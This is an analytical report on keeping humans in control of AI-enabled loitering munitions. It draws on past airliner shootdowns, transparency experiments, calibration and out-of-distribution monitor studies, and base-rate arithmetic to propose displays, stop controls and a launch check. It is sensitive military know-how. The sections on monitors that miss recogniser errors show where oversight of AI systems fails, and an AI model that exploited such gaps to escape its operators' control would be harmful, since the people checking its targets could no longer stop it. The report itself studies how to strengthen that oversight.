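On 8 January 2020 a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. The unit used a Tor-M1, a Russian-made tracked vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles.

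The Tor's display reportedly showed the airliner in the wrong place. Binnie (2020) summarises an initial report by Iran's civil aviation authority that the system was misaligned by 107 degrees. The authority gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees in its text and 56 degrees on its map. With an error of 107 degrees, an aircraft 10 km away appears about 16 km from its true position. An aircraft climbing away from the airport would have seemed to be approaching from somewhere else, and the crew took the airliner for a hostile target.

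A misalignment of this kind is hard to notice on the screen because distance, height and speed can all be right while every bearing is wrong by the same amount. To detect it, the crew has to compare the display with something outside the vehicle, such as a landmark, the usual line of departures from the airport or the tracks held by a command centre. According to the Jersey Evening Post's account of the Iranian report, the crew had moved the battery without properly reorienting it and could not communicate with their command centre. They therefore could not check their display against the centre's tracks, the most useful comparison, and the centre could not tell them to hold fire.

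The time the operator had before the first launch is less clear than in the earlier cases. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* says the second missile exploded 12 seconds after the first. That indicates the pace of the attack, but the decision to fire came earlier.

Iranian investigators blamed a chain of errors by the unit: the misalignment, the failed communications, the misidentification and two launches without a superior's approval. They said avoiding any one of these would have prevented the shootdown. Aviation accident inquiries do not assign criminal blame, but in April 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to 13 years in prison on the basis that he had fired without permission. It gave nine other defendants shorter terms. Relatives of the dead rejected the trial because they believed it protected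 more senior officials.

Ukraine had already rejected the final accident report. In the BBC's *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752*, foreign minister Dmytro Kuleba says the investigation was biased, relied on selective evidence and failed to reveal the root causes. Iran had an interest in an explanation that blamed only one crew, and it had admitted the missile strike only under pressure. In the foreword to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Justin Trudeau recalls that Canada announced the finding first and Iran then had to concede it. An annex to the same document covers why Iran left its airspace open that night, a decision that no missile crew could have made. The misalignment is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the state whose forces fired. Even if it is true, it does not explain why airliners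 were still taking off past units that were ready to shoot.

### Sorting the faults

The table sorts the faults by type. It leaves out the F/A-18 because the public findings are too general to sort this way. The entries for flight 752 follow Iran's account, except the one on open airspace.

| Case | Display | Training | Procedure | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Large screens lacked altitude; the IFF zone did not follow the aircraft | Too little practice in telling airliners from attackers | Nobody confirmed the reports of a dive before the captain fired | The captain's air adviser also had to handle radio reports; an inexperienced officer ran air defence |
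| Tornado | Missile symbol for an aircraft; possibly no cockpit warning of the IFF failure | Speed and trust, with little on false alarms | Broad criteria; missing IFF codes; a return route that ignored the Patriot batteries | The battery operated before its communications equipment arrived |
| Flight 752 | False bearing; no established design fault | No clear finding | The crew did not realign the unit and fired without approval | No contact with superiors; airspace left open |

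A better display would have helped with only some of these errors. An arrow showing that Iran Air 655 was climbing would have contradicted the reports of a dive, but it would not have corrected the F-14 label. For the Tornado, the screen could have shown which criteria the target had met and that an aircraft might also meet them, but not an air picture that the battery had no equipment to receive. A Tor could perhaps be designed not to fire after a move until the crew had confirmed its heading, although a crew in a hurry might confirm it without checking.

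Training and procedure are hard to separate in the Patriot case. The crew did what the Army had taught them and what the rules allowed, so a more obedient crew would also have fired. On the Vincennes, the remedy was simpler. Crowe wanted the air adviser or the air-defence officer to confirm any important report that changed the tactical picture as the captain was about to fire, which would have taken one look at a console.

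### What carries over to weapons that use machine learning

None of these systems used machine learning. Their software followed rules that engineers had written, and Puscas describes such automation as generally predictable and autonomous systems as less so. She still treats automated systems as a useful guide to autonomous ones, because operators of both may face very similar problems.

AI-enabled weapons have the same problem with rare targets, because software trained on pictures of tanks also produces false matches. They can also store wrong information about themselves. A drone that has the wrong position or heading may search the wrong village and report no fault. A box around a vehicle on a pilot's screen, like the missile symbol on the Patriot display, shows the software's conclusion without the evidence behind it.

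A bad classification may be harder to fix when a neural network made it. The British board could examine the Patriot criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network has no list of criteria to narrow, so engineers have to collect new examples, retrain it and test it again. The new version may make different mistakes, so a crew that has learned the old version's weaknesses may misjudge the new one.

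The operator's position also differs. A drone pilot with a clear video feed can see the truck, whereas the crew of the Vincennes could not see the airliner and worked from codes and numbers. But all these crews were dealing with a particular aircraft before they fired, while the platoon has no particular target at launch. If its munition later selects a tractor, there may be nobody watching to use even the one minute that the Patriot crew had.

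## How can a display show what the weapon is doing and what it will do next?

If the platoon's munition selects a tractor, a person watching has to notice the selection, recognise the mistake and realise that the munition will dive, all in time to stop the dive. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley's standard 1995 account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

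Puscas gives the example of a tactical commander. At the first level, the commander knows where enemy and friendly forces are and what they can do. At the second, the commander understands how the arrival of several enemy aircraft affects the mission. At the third, the commander can predict where and how those aircraft will attack, and can choose a response. An error at one level leads to errors at the levels above it. On the Vincennes, the captain heard a false altitude report, took it as a sign of attack and expected the aircraft to strike his ship.

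The operator of an autonomous weapon has to keep track of the weapon as well as the village and its traffic. A soldier may see clearly that a vehicle is a tractor but not know that the software has classified it as an armoured vehicle.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Puscas uses three requirements from Johnson and colleagues (2014) for controlling an autonomous system. Observability means the operator can monitor the system's status. Predictability means the operator understands how the system behaves, and so what it is likely to do. Directability means the operator can influence it.

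While a drone with terminal guidance keeps its radio link, the pilot can watch live video, know its course towards the chosen target and make small corrections. If the link fails, the pilot can only predict what the drone will do. The same is true of a fire-and-forget missile from launch. If a weapon may lose its link, the operator therefore has to learn how it will behave before launching it.

A stop button is of little use to an operator who cannot see that the weapon has picked the wrong vehicle.

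### The agent transparency model

Designers need more specific guidance than these requirements to decide what to put on the screen. In 2014 Chen and colleagues proposed such guidance, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. An agent here is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence. An interface is transparent if it lets the operator understand the agent's intentions, reasoning, plans and performance. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, describes the model's three levels.

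Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the platoon's munition, the screen might show that it is searching the northern half of the box and has 18 minutes left. Level 2 adds the reasoning, including any constraints. The screen could show that the munition has selected one vehicle because its outline matches a tracked carrier, and has passed over another because it is outside the box. Level 3 adds the expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty. Here the screen could show that the munition should hit the vehicle in 25 seconds, but that smoke is hiding part of the target.

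Level 2 is the hardest to provide for a neural network because the network has no list of criteria to display. The screen can show the image that produced the match, but any written explanation of the match would itself be an estimate.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which build on one another, Chen's are independent, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator who is short of time might need only the proposed action and its expected result. Operators often have little time to decide whether to stop a weapon, but according to Bhaskara, nobody had tested Chen's suggestion by 2017.

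### What the experiments found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest support for the model. College students each played an operator managing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative, and the student chose between them. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added reasons, such as a vehicle's speed and sensor coverage. The third added uncertainties, such as how fog might affect speed.

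The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. The table uses the acceptance and rejection rates in Bhaskara's review. The two basic-plan rates are derived from the differences she reports, and the last column is calculated from the five correct and three wrong recommendations in each set.

| Display | Accepted a correct plan | Rejected a wrong plan | Right choices overall |
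|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | about 76% | about 55% | about 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

With the basic plan, the students did only slightly better than the 62.5 percent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Showing uncertainty made almost no difference when the software was right, but it helped them catch its mistakes, which is the more important result for a weapon. Even with the fullest display, they accepted about one wrong plan in five.

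Neither workload nor response time increased. But the students were in a laboratory, and Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Real displays can be less reliable. If the Tor crew's bearings were wrong, as Iran says, a fuller explanation based on them would have made the error more convincing.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface, and separated predicted outcomes from uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise. This time, however, participants took significantly longer to decide. An early account of this work, *Intelligent Agent Transparency: The Design and Evaluation of an Interface*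 (2016), also reports that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even as performance improved.

Other experiments found that extra detail could be useless or harmful. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy through a simulated city while software suggested route changes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw the reason and the age of the report behind it. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the reason, but adding the report's age cancelled this benefit. Participants also reported more trust under the two conditions where they performed worse, so an operator's trust in a display is poor evidence that it works.

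Chen and colleagues suggest that the report's age was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the route is dangerous or that the fog has cleared. A commander needs to know how old information is, but the display should also make clear why its age matters. "Civilians last counted 40 minutes ago; count again before launch" is more useful than the time alone.

In a second convoy experiment, participants had information about both routes. When the software gave reasons, people who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better than the others. The reasons appeared to harm the performance of complacency-prone participants more than they improved anyone else's.

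Selkowitz and colleagues tested four versions of a display for a simulated robot that carried a squad's supplies. They paused the simulation to ask participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed predicted outcomes as well as the robot's status and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Workload was the same with all four versions.

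More information did not generally raise workload in these experiments, although it sometimes slowed decisions. Helldin and colleagues (2014), however, found that workload did rise in a task closer to weapons use. Participants classified more targets correctly when their software showed its sensors' accuracy and uncertainty, but they took longer and had a higher workload. Later reviews have linked transparency with more accurate use of automation, without added time or higher perceived workload.

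These results are a better guide to what helps people understand software than to how soldiers would perform under fire. Participants in both the Mercado experiment and its replication were students. Tatasciore and Loft note in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* that time pressure can make people use decision aids less accurately and raise their perceived workload.

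### What belongs on the screen

Puscas writes that interfaces for autonomous systems need to show the automation's current mode and limits, help the operator switch modes, and make the system's actions understandable and predictable. The layout below applies this advice to a loitering munition and draws on the shootdowns described earlier. It is an inference from these sources, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

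The display should first show the munition's mode, because the operator needs it to interpret everything else. A munition might be flying to its search area, searching, tracking a vehicle, attacking or breaking off. The indicator should show the mode the munition last reported, because the munition may never have received the operator's command to change. If a change of mode alters what a button does, the button's label should change too.

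A map can show the search area, the munition's estimated position and the time left. If jamming makes the position uncertain, a circle covering the possible positions shows this better than a dot. The map should include landmarks that the operator can compare with the video, such as a church or a bridge, because the operator may otherwise miss a navigation error.

For each object the software has classified, the operator needs an image, the label and a clear sign of whether the label came from the software or was typed by a person, as the "F-14" tag on the Vincennes was. The display should also mark objects the software has classified but ignored. An operator who sees one tractor labelled a truck and another a tank has some warning, before an attack begins, that the software makes mistakes. Confidence scores could also help, if operators can interpret them.

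The display should state plainly the weapon's next intended action and when it will happen, such as "will attack this vehicle in 25 seconds unless stopped". A line on the map can connect the munition to the vehicle. This provides the projection in Level 3, so the operator doesn't have to work out under pressure what a mode and a label will lead to.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the problems of military robotics. A signal-strength reading does not show whether the picture is current, and a frozen image of an empty road looks much like a live one. The screen should therefore show the age of the last report and fade the picture when it is too old to rely on. Beside the picture, the screen should show what the munition will do if the link fails, such as end the search or continue for five minutes.

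Operators have to notice alerts while attending to everything else happening around them. People cannot watch a quiet screen attentively for long, and Puscas reports a suggestion that occasional messages could prompt them to check the system's status. Too many messages, however, would make the important ones easy to miss. The display should interrupt the operator when the munition selects a target, civilians enter the box or the link is failing, but not when the munition makes a routine turn at the edge of the box.

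The choice of alerts can also shape how a unit works. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review mainly about drones in civil emergencies, Longo (2026) argues that the alerts an interface favours gradually become people's model of how the work should be done. He also warns that oversight rules can become dashboard prompts, leaving operators formally responsible but without a practical chance to interrupt.

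### The stop control and its delay

Boulanin and colleagues point out that a supervisor can prevent an attack only if they have a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The time an operator has to decide is the time from target selection to impact, minus the delay in the picture reaching the operator, the delay in the command reaching the weapon, and the time the munition needs to break off.

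Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition selects a vehicle 1 km away and flies at it at 40 metres per second, so it will hit in 25 seconds. If the picture arrives two seconds late, the command takes one second and the munition needs three seconds to pull away, the operator has 19 seconds to decide whether to abort. If the munition selects the vehicle at 300 metres, it will hit in 7.5 seconds and the operator has 1.5 seconds, which is too little time to examine an image and judge it.

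The countdown on the screen should run to the last moment when a stop command would work, not to impact. If the munition often selects targets at short range, a better stop button will not give the operator enough time to intervene. Designers could make the munition circle once before attacking, or the commander could choose a weapon that waits for approval.

The stop control should be a separate button that works in every mode, without a menu. After the operator presses it, the screen should show whether the command has only been sent, has been received, or has stopped the attack. If the command is waiting for someone else's authorisation, as happened with the launch aboard the Vincennes, the screen should show the missing step.

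The operator also needs to know what the munition will do after a "stop" command. A munition that breaks off an attack still has a warhead and has to go somewhere. It might resume its search, climb and wait, or crash in a chosen empty field. A command that cancels one attack but lets the munition look for another target should not have the same label as one that ends the mission.

### One person and many vehicles

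These tasks get harder when one person supervises a group. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) cites an estimate by Cummings (2010) that one operator can manage about four or five unmanned vehicles with substantial automation, such as an autopilot. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which mental workload rose with the number of agents. The number one person can manage depends on how much work each vehicle requires and how often several need attention at once.

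Suppose the operator needs eight seconds to check a selected vehicle and has 19 seconds to stop each attack. If two munitions select targets at the same moment, the operator can check both in 16 seconds. Checking three would take 24 seconds, so the last check would finish too late. The software could prevent this by letting only two munitions start attacks at a time while the others circle.

A group display cannot show every video feed at full size, so software has to summarise and rank them. Longo notes that the information a swarm operator sees has already been filtered, fused, scored and prioritised. For stop decisions, the attack with the least time left should come first, even if the software ranks another target as more important. The summary should also make exceptions obvious, for example by showing "seven searching, one not reporting" instead of an overall green light. The operator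 needs separate controls to stop one munition and to stop them all.

### Orders in plain language

The "orchestrator" that DIU wants would let one person direct a fleet by voice or text. A spoken order leaves a lot unsaid. Western armies often rely on this in mission command, where a commander explains what to achieve and lets subordinates decide how. Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, defines the commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Human subordinates can fill the gaps from training and common sense, but software may fill them with default settings that the commander has never seen.

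Armies already check whether people have understood an order. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, describe two kinds of briefing for this. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, timings and risks. The commander can correct misunderstandings during either briefing. As a warning, Madison and colleagues describe the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah, where units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines in the confusion.

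The same principle suggests that software should read back an order before acting on it. Suppose the company commander says, "Stop any armour coming down the valley road before noon." A useful read-back would state that the munition will search a marked stretch of road from 11:20 to 11:50, attack tracked and wheeled armoured vehicles without further approval, attack only once, and end the search if the link fails. Repeating the commander's words would show only that the speech recognition had worked.

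The map should show the area, the text should give the conditions, and the commander should be able to correct either. The commander might then notice that the software has chosen the wrong road, or has taken "stop" to mean "destroy" when the commander meant to block the road. In the text, the phrase "without asking again" is especially important because it turns a request for surveillance or support into permission for an autonomous attack.

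The read-back should come from the settings that the munition will load. If a language model writes a separate summary, the summary may be right while the settings are wrong. The software should also read back any change during the flight, at least if it affects the targets, area or time, because it may call for a new legal assessment.

Chen and colleagues also argue for communication in both directions. Software might show that it chose a route to satisfy three constraints, and an operator with newer intelligence might tell it to ignore one. They suggest adding a chat box to their simulation, but warn that it would require extensive training or software that is very good at understanding language.

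Madison and colleagues describe briefings between people, so their account supports the principle of read-back but does not show that a machine version works. A read-back also takes time, and a tired commander may approve it without reading it.

### Two screens for the platoon

During the search, most of the operator's screen is a map of the search box, with the munition's position and the village church marked. A strip across the top reads "Searching: 18 minutes left. Will attack armoured vehicles without asking." The live picture is beside the map, with the age of the last report underneath. The screen also shows, beside the map, that the search will end one minute after the link is lost. This sketch assumes the designers have settled on that rule. A short list shows what the software has classified so far, including two tractors it has ignored.

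When the munition selects a vehicle, the list and the routine readings disappear. The picture fills the screen, with the label "armoured vehicle" and the words "Attack under way. You can stop it for 19 seconds." The stop button stays where it was. The operator sees that the vehicle is a tractor with a snow plough, presses the button and waits for the message "attack broken off". The munition then climbs and waits until the operator tells it to resume or end the search.

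The company commander gets a shorter summary on a tablet. Before launch, it shows the box, the time limit, the permitted target types, the number of possible attacks, the time of the last civilian count, how to stop the munition and what the munition does without a link. It also shows that the software cannot distinguish an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier. The commander has to approve these particular settings, and the summary reappears if the box or the target types are later changed.

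After launch, the commander's tablet shows only events that could change the decision, such as a selected target, a lost link or new civilians in the area. The commander does not need live video. The commander must also be able to send information to the operator. For example, if an observer tells the commander that a school bus is entering the village, the commander can mark it on the map, and the mark appears on the operator's screen with an alert.

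When giving approval, the commander should also settle who can stop an attack. If the operator has to radio for permission and the exchange takes 15 seconds, only four of the 19 seconds remain to check the picture and press the button. The summary could therefore include a standing instruction that the operator may stop any attack without asking, but only the commander may authorise the search to resume.

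## How can a decision aid warn that the weapon is unsafe to use?

The platoon's screens show what the munition is doing and what it will do next. But they would look much the same if its recognition software had become unreliable, because the software does not normally raise an alarm when it mislabels a vehicle. To warn the commander, a decision aid has to compare current conditions with those in which engineers tested the munition, and estimate how many of its target matches will be wrong.

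### Why a recogniser fails without an error message

A recogniser is software, usually a neural network, that finds objects in an image and labels them. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting it until its labels match the ones they supplied. It may learn different patterns from those a soldier would use to identify a tank. If most of the tanks in the pictures are dark shapes on green fields, it may not recognise a whitewashed tank on snow. Nets and branches can also hide the outline of a tank's hull. Jamming can corrupt the video sent to a recogniser on the operator's computer, or the position fix of a drone that carries its own recogniser.

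In all these cases the calculation finishes normally and produces a result. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that image classifiers typically end in a layer that makes the scores for all classes add up to one. If a network trained to recognise only tanks, troop carriers and trucks is given an image of a tractor with a snow plough, it must therefore divide the whole score among those three classes, and might give "troop carrier" 0.9.

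The software can also miss a vehicle. Detectors draw a box only when a score passes a threshold, so a road with a low-scoring vehicle looks the same on screen as an empty one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on one collection of street scenes and tested on another. Most of its errors were missed objects. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that object detectors give no probability that an area is empty. The software therefore has no confidence figure for a message such as "No civilians detected."

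The best recent test on military images is reported in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). The study tested eight families of publicly available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 new images of people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers. Snow, rain or trees obscured some scenes. The best detector scored 29.3 percent on average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. On a stricter measure that requires the box drawn around each object to fit tightly, no detector reached 10 percent for small objects seen from the air.

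Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities improved detection in aerial images but worsened it in images taken from ground level. One detector's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 percent on the aerial images and fell from 26.9 to 18.9 percent on the ground images. These results show how badly civilian training can transfer, but they do not measure the effect of snow, because all the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, so viewpoint and location changed together. Some scores were also low because the box the software drew around a tank left out the gun barrel, which would hardly matter to a soldier. But the test was easier than the platoon's task because it counted tanks and vans as one class.

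Engineers can recover some of the accuracy a detector loses in a new region if they know where the weapon will be used. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) generated artificial aerial images to adapt vehicle detectors to new regions. This improved average precision by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original region alone.

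### When a confidence score can be believed

Many recognisers give a score with each label, and an operator will naturally read 0.8 as an 80 percent chance of being right. That is correct only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. Under the strict definition in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026), whenever the software assigns a class the score *s*, the true probability of that class is *s*.

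The usual summary of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test detections into groups with similar scores, compare the average score in each group with the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (detections in group ÷ all detections) × |share right − average score|

In an invented example, a test produces 1,000 detections. In 600 of them, the average confidence score is 0.95 and 93 percent are right, a gap of 0.02. In the other 400, the average score is 0.70 and 60 percent are right, a gap of 0.10. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 0.05. If snow cuts accuracy to 70 percent in the first group and 45 percent in the second, but the operator still sees the same scores, the ECE rises to 0.25.

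A recogniser can have a low ECE even if its scores don't help anyone pick out its mistakes. For example, one that gave every vehicle a score of 0.6 and was right 60 percent of the time would have an ECE of zero. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on finding people in infrared drone images, shows that the estimated error also depends on whether engineers average over detections or over whole images. A buyer who sees only a calibration error of 2 percent cannot tell which method the engineers used.

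The calibration of a detector's confidence scores often fails in new conditions. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), the detector may then be overconfident or underconfident, and the error can vary with the class, size and location of the object. Engineers normally correct the scores by fitting a curve to labelled examples, which might lower a score of 0.99 to 0.85. But those examples have to come from the new conditions, and a platoon arriving in a snowy village has no labelled examples from there.

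Calibration can survive some changes in conditions. Dong and colleagues prove that it does if, among images with the same score, the average true probability of each class stays the same. Their training method tries to bring this about with unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, which somebody still has to take. Correcting the scores also does not make the recogniser itself more accurate. In one experiment described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, recalibration made a detector's confidence scores more reliable in fog, but the detector still placed its boxes less accurately.

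### Detecting unfamiliar input

Scores can mislead in new conditions, so engineers add separate software, called a monitor, to detect them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues built three kinds of monitor for a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026).

An operating-conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against declared limits. An input monitor measured four properties of each picture, such as brightness and the amount of visible edges, and rejected pictures whose values were extreme compared with those of the training pictures. A model-behaviour monitor examined numbers inside the network and rejected detections whose numbers differed from those of correct detections in training.

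On 2,212 test pictures, the runway detector missed the runway, found a false one or placed its box badly 20.2 percent of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Good pictures rejected, as a share of all pictures | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
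| Input | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught half the errors, but they did so by rejecting 41 percent of all the pictures. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 percent of the errors. The detector was only slightly more reliable on pictures that passed every monitor than on pictures that nobody had checked, and it had been right on about three in four of the rejected pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that so many false rejections make the monitors unfit for safety-critical use as they stand.

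They also degraded the pictures artificially. In the heaviest fog, the input monitor caught 96 percent of the errors, but only by rejecting 95 percent of all the pictures. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the error rate nearly doubled to 39 percent and the input monitor caught only about one error in six. This kind of blur is dangerous because it can confuse the recogniser without changing the picture enough to set off the warning.

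Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, got a similar result with military radar images (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). They trained networks to recognise ten types of target from simulated radar images with added noise, then tested them on real ones. Their monitor measured the distance between the network's internal description of each new image and the closest description of a reference image. It flagged the new image as unfamiliar if that distance was greater than for 99 percent of the reference images.

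The monitor flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, but it did much worse on images that a weapon might encounter. In the main set of 1,345 real images, four networks misclassified between 8 and 24 percent of the images that the monitor had passed as familiar, and correctly classified between 52 and 78 percent of the images it had flagged. The monitor also flagged between 48 and 92 percent of the simulated images that lacked the added noise, although the networks classified at least 91 percent of that set correctly.

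Each network did worse on the real images that triggered a warning than on the rest, so a warning is enough to justify asking a person to look again. The absence of a warning should not be treated as clearance to attack, because the monitor only checks for unfamiliar input. A tractor that closely resembles a troop carrier is a familiar image, so the monitor is unlikely to flag it.

### What "95 percent accurate" leaves out

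Suppose the conditions match the tests, and the recogniser finds 95 percent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. In a trial with 100 of each, it flags 95 armoured vehicles and two civilian ones, so about 98 percent of its alarms are right.

Now suppose the weapon scans an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It flags 19 of those 20. It also flags 2 percent of the 980 civilian vehicles, which is about 20. About half the vehicles it flags are now civilian, although the software has not changed. If the vehicles pass in random order, a munition that attacks the first one it flags has roughly an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

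The earlier tractor example worked the same way, and there is a general formula. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, then:

share of alarms that are right = 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

A commander who wants at least 95 percent of alarms to be correct can solve the formula for *p*, which statisticians call the base rate. With this recogniser, military vehicles would have to make up at least 29 percent of the traffic. They may do so on a road behind the enemy's front line, but not in a village on market day.

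Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The recogniser labels about 98 percent of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, but so would a broken one that never flagged anything, because 98 percent of the vehicles are civilian. Calibrated confidence scores can also mislead. If engineers calibrated the alarm in the trial with equal numbers of each type of vehicle, it would show a confidence of 0.98 but be right only half the time on this road.

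Puscas asks what an operator should do when a display shows an 87 percent probability that a target is legitimate. It is unclear whether 87 percent is high enough to attack, what the other 13 percent consists of, and whether people would react differently to "13 percent uncertain". Whether a target is legitimate also depends on more than recognising a vehicle correctly, so the software should not show a probability of legitimacy at all.

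A more useful message would give the expected local result in whole vehicles: "Of every 10 vehicles this weapon flags here, expect about 5 to be civilian." Below it, the screen should show the traffic estimate used to calculate the figure and how old that estimate is. If the intelligence staff think there are between 10 and 40 military vehicles among the 1,000, the message should read "expect 3 to 7 to be civilian". If nobody has tested the recogniser in snow, the screen should give no number and instead read "Error rate in snow unknown. Do not rely on the label."

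### A launch check, step by step

The launch check proposed here combines these warnings into advice a company commander could use. The runway monitors are only a partial model for it, because an aircraft landing on a known runway has a much narrower task than a munition searching a village.

Before the weapon reaches the unit, the engineers attach a test record to each version of the software. The record lists the terrain, weather, light, target types, civilian vehicles and jamming covered by the tests, with the number of trials and errors for each. The number of trials matters because "tested in snow" could mean three launches. Even if a weapon made no errors in 30 trials, its true error rate could plausibly be almost 10 percent.

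At launch, the decision aid reads the search box, time limit and target types from the settings the munition will load. It takes the weather from a forecast or sensor and the civilian traffic from the latest intelligence report. The operator should only have to enter information that no system can supply, such as what a scout has just seen.

The software then compares each item with the test record and gives one of four results: match, mismatch, not tested or data missing. It must never replace missing data with a default that counts as a match. It should also compare combinations of items, because separate tests in snow and in villages do not show how the weapon performs in a snowy village. If a camera drone is already over the area and its camera resembles the munition's, an input monitor can check the drone's pictures too.

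For the platoon, with some further invented details, the comparison might look like this:

| Item | Test record | Planned use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground and season | Open fields, summer | Village, snow | Mismatch |
| Targets | Tanks | All armoured vehicles | Partly untested |
| Civilian vehicles | None present | About 20 tractors | Not tested |
| Jamming | None | Reported this morning | Not tested |
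| Civilian count | Must be under 30 minutes old | Three hours old | Out of date |
| Software | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 | Not tested |

The software uses these results to produce one of three recommendations. A higher command should set the rules for these recommendations, with advice from engineers and lawyers, so that nobody has to decide on an acceptable error rate under fire.

"Launch" requires every important item to match, the data to be recent and the expected share of wrong alarms to be below the set limit. The screen should show this result as "no known mismatch" rather than "safe", because the check cannot establish that the weapon is safe. "Restrict" applies when the commander can remove or compensate for the problem, for example by moving the box away from the houses, shortening the search or having a person approve each target. "Do not launch" applies when a serious mismatch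 or gap would remain even with every available restriction in place.

The platoon would get "do not launch", followed by the main reason and what would change the advice: "Recognition untested in snow and near tractors. Possible alternative: operator approves each target from live video." The operator can do this only if the munition has such a mode and the link is good enough. Moving the box out of the village would reduce the danger to civilians, but the recogniser would still be untested in snow.

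The commander may have good reasons to override the advice. For example, a scout may be watching three tanks on an empty road, or the platoon may be about to lose its position. The system should let the commander proceed, but record who decided, when, which warnings were on the screen and what reason the commander gave. The commander should give the reason aloud, because a spoken sentence takes only a few seconds and records more detail than a ticked box. An override button that people press out of habit would become one of the dashboard prompts that Longo warns about. Engineers should also receive the record, because frequent overrides may mean that the limits are wrong or that the system needs testing in conditions that units often meet.

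### Where the check breaks

The check can compare only conditions that somebody has measured. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that it is almost impossible to assemble data covering every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce one. Just five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three of light and four levels of jamming make 240 combinations. In the runway experiment, the declared conditions required clear weather, but the pictures carried no weather data, so the operating-conditions monitor could not check for fog. The researchers also found that only 64 percent of the original training pictures fell within the declared flight limits. Without an audit, a test record can therefore misstate the conditions its data cover.

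Civilian data go out of date quickly. If another 980 civilian vehicles enter the area in the example above, two in three alarms will be wrong instead of one in two. SIPRI's report with the ICRC concludes that users need to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon where changing circumstances could invalidate the planning assumptions. Advice to launch should therefore have an expiry time, and the software should repeat the comparison during the search whenever new information arrives. If the munition may lose its link, the check before launch has to assume the heaviest civilian traffic that could plausibly arrive before the search ends.

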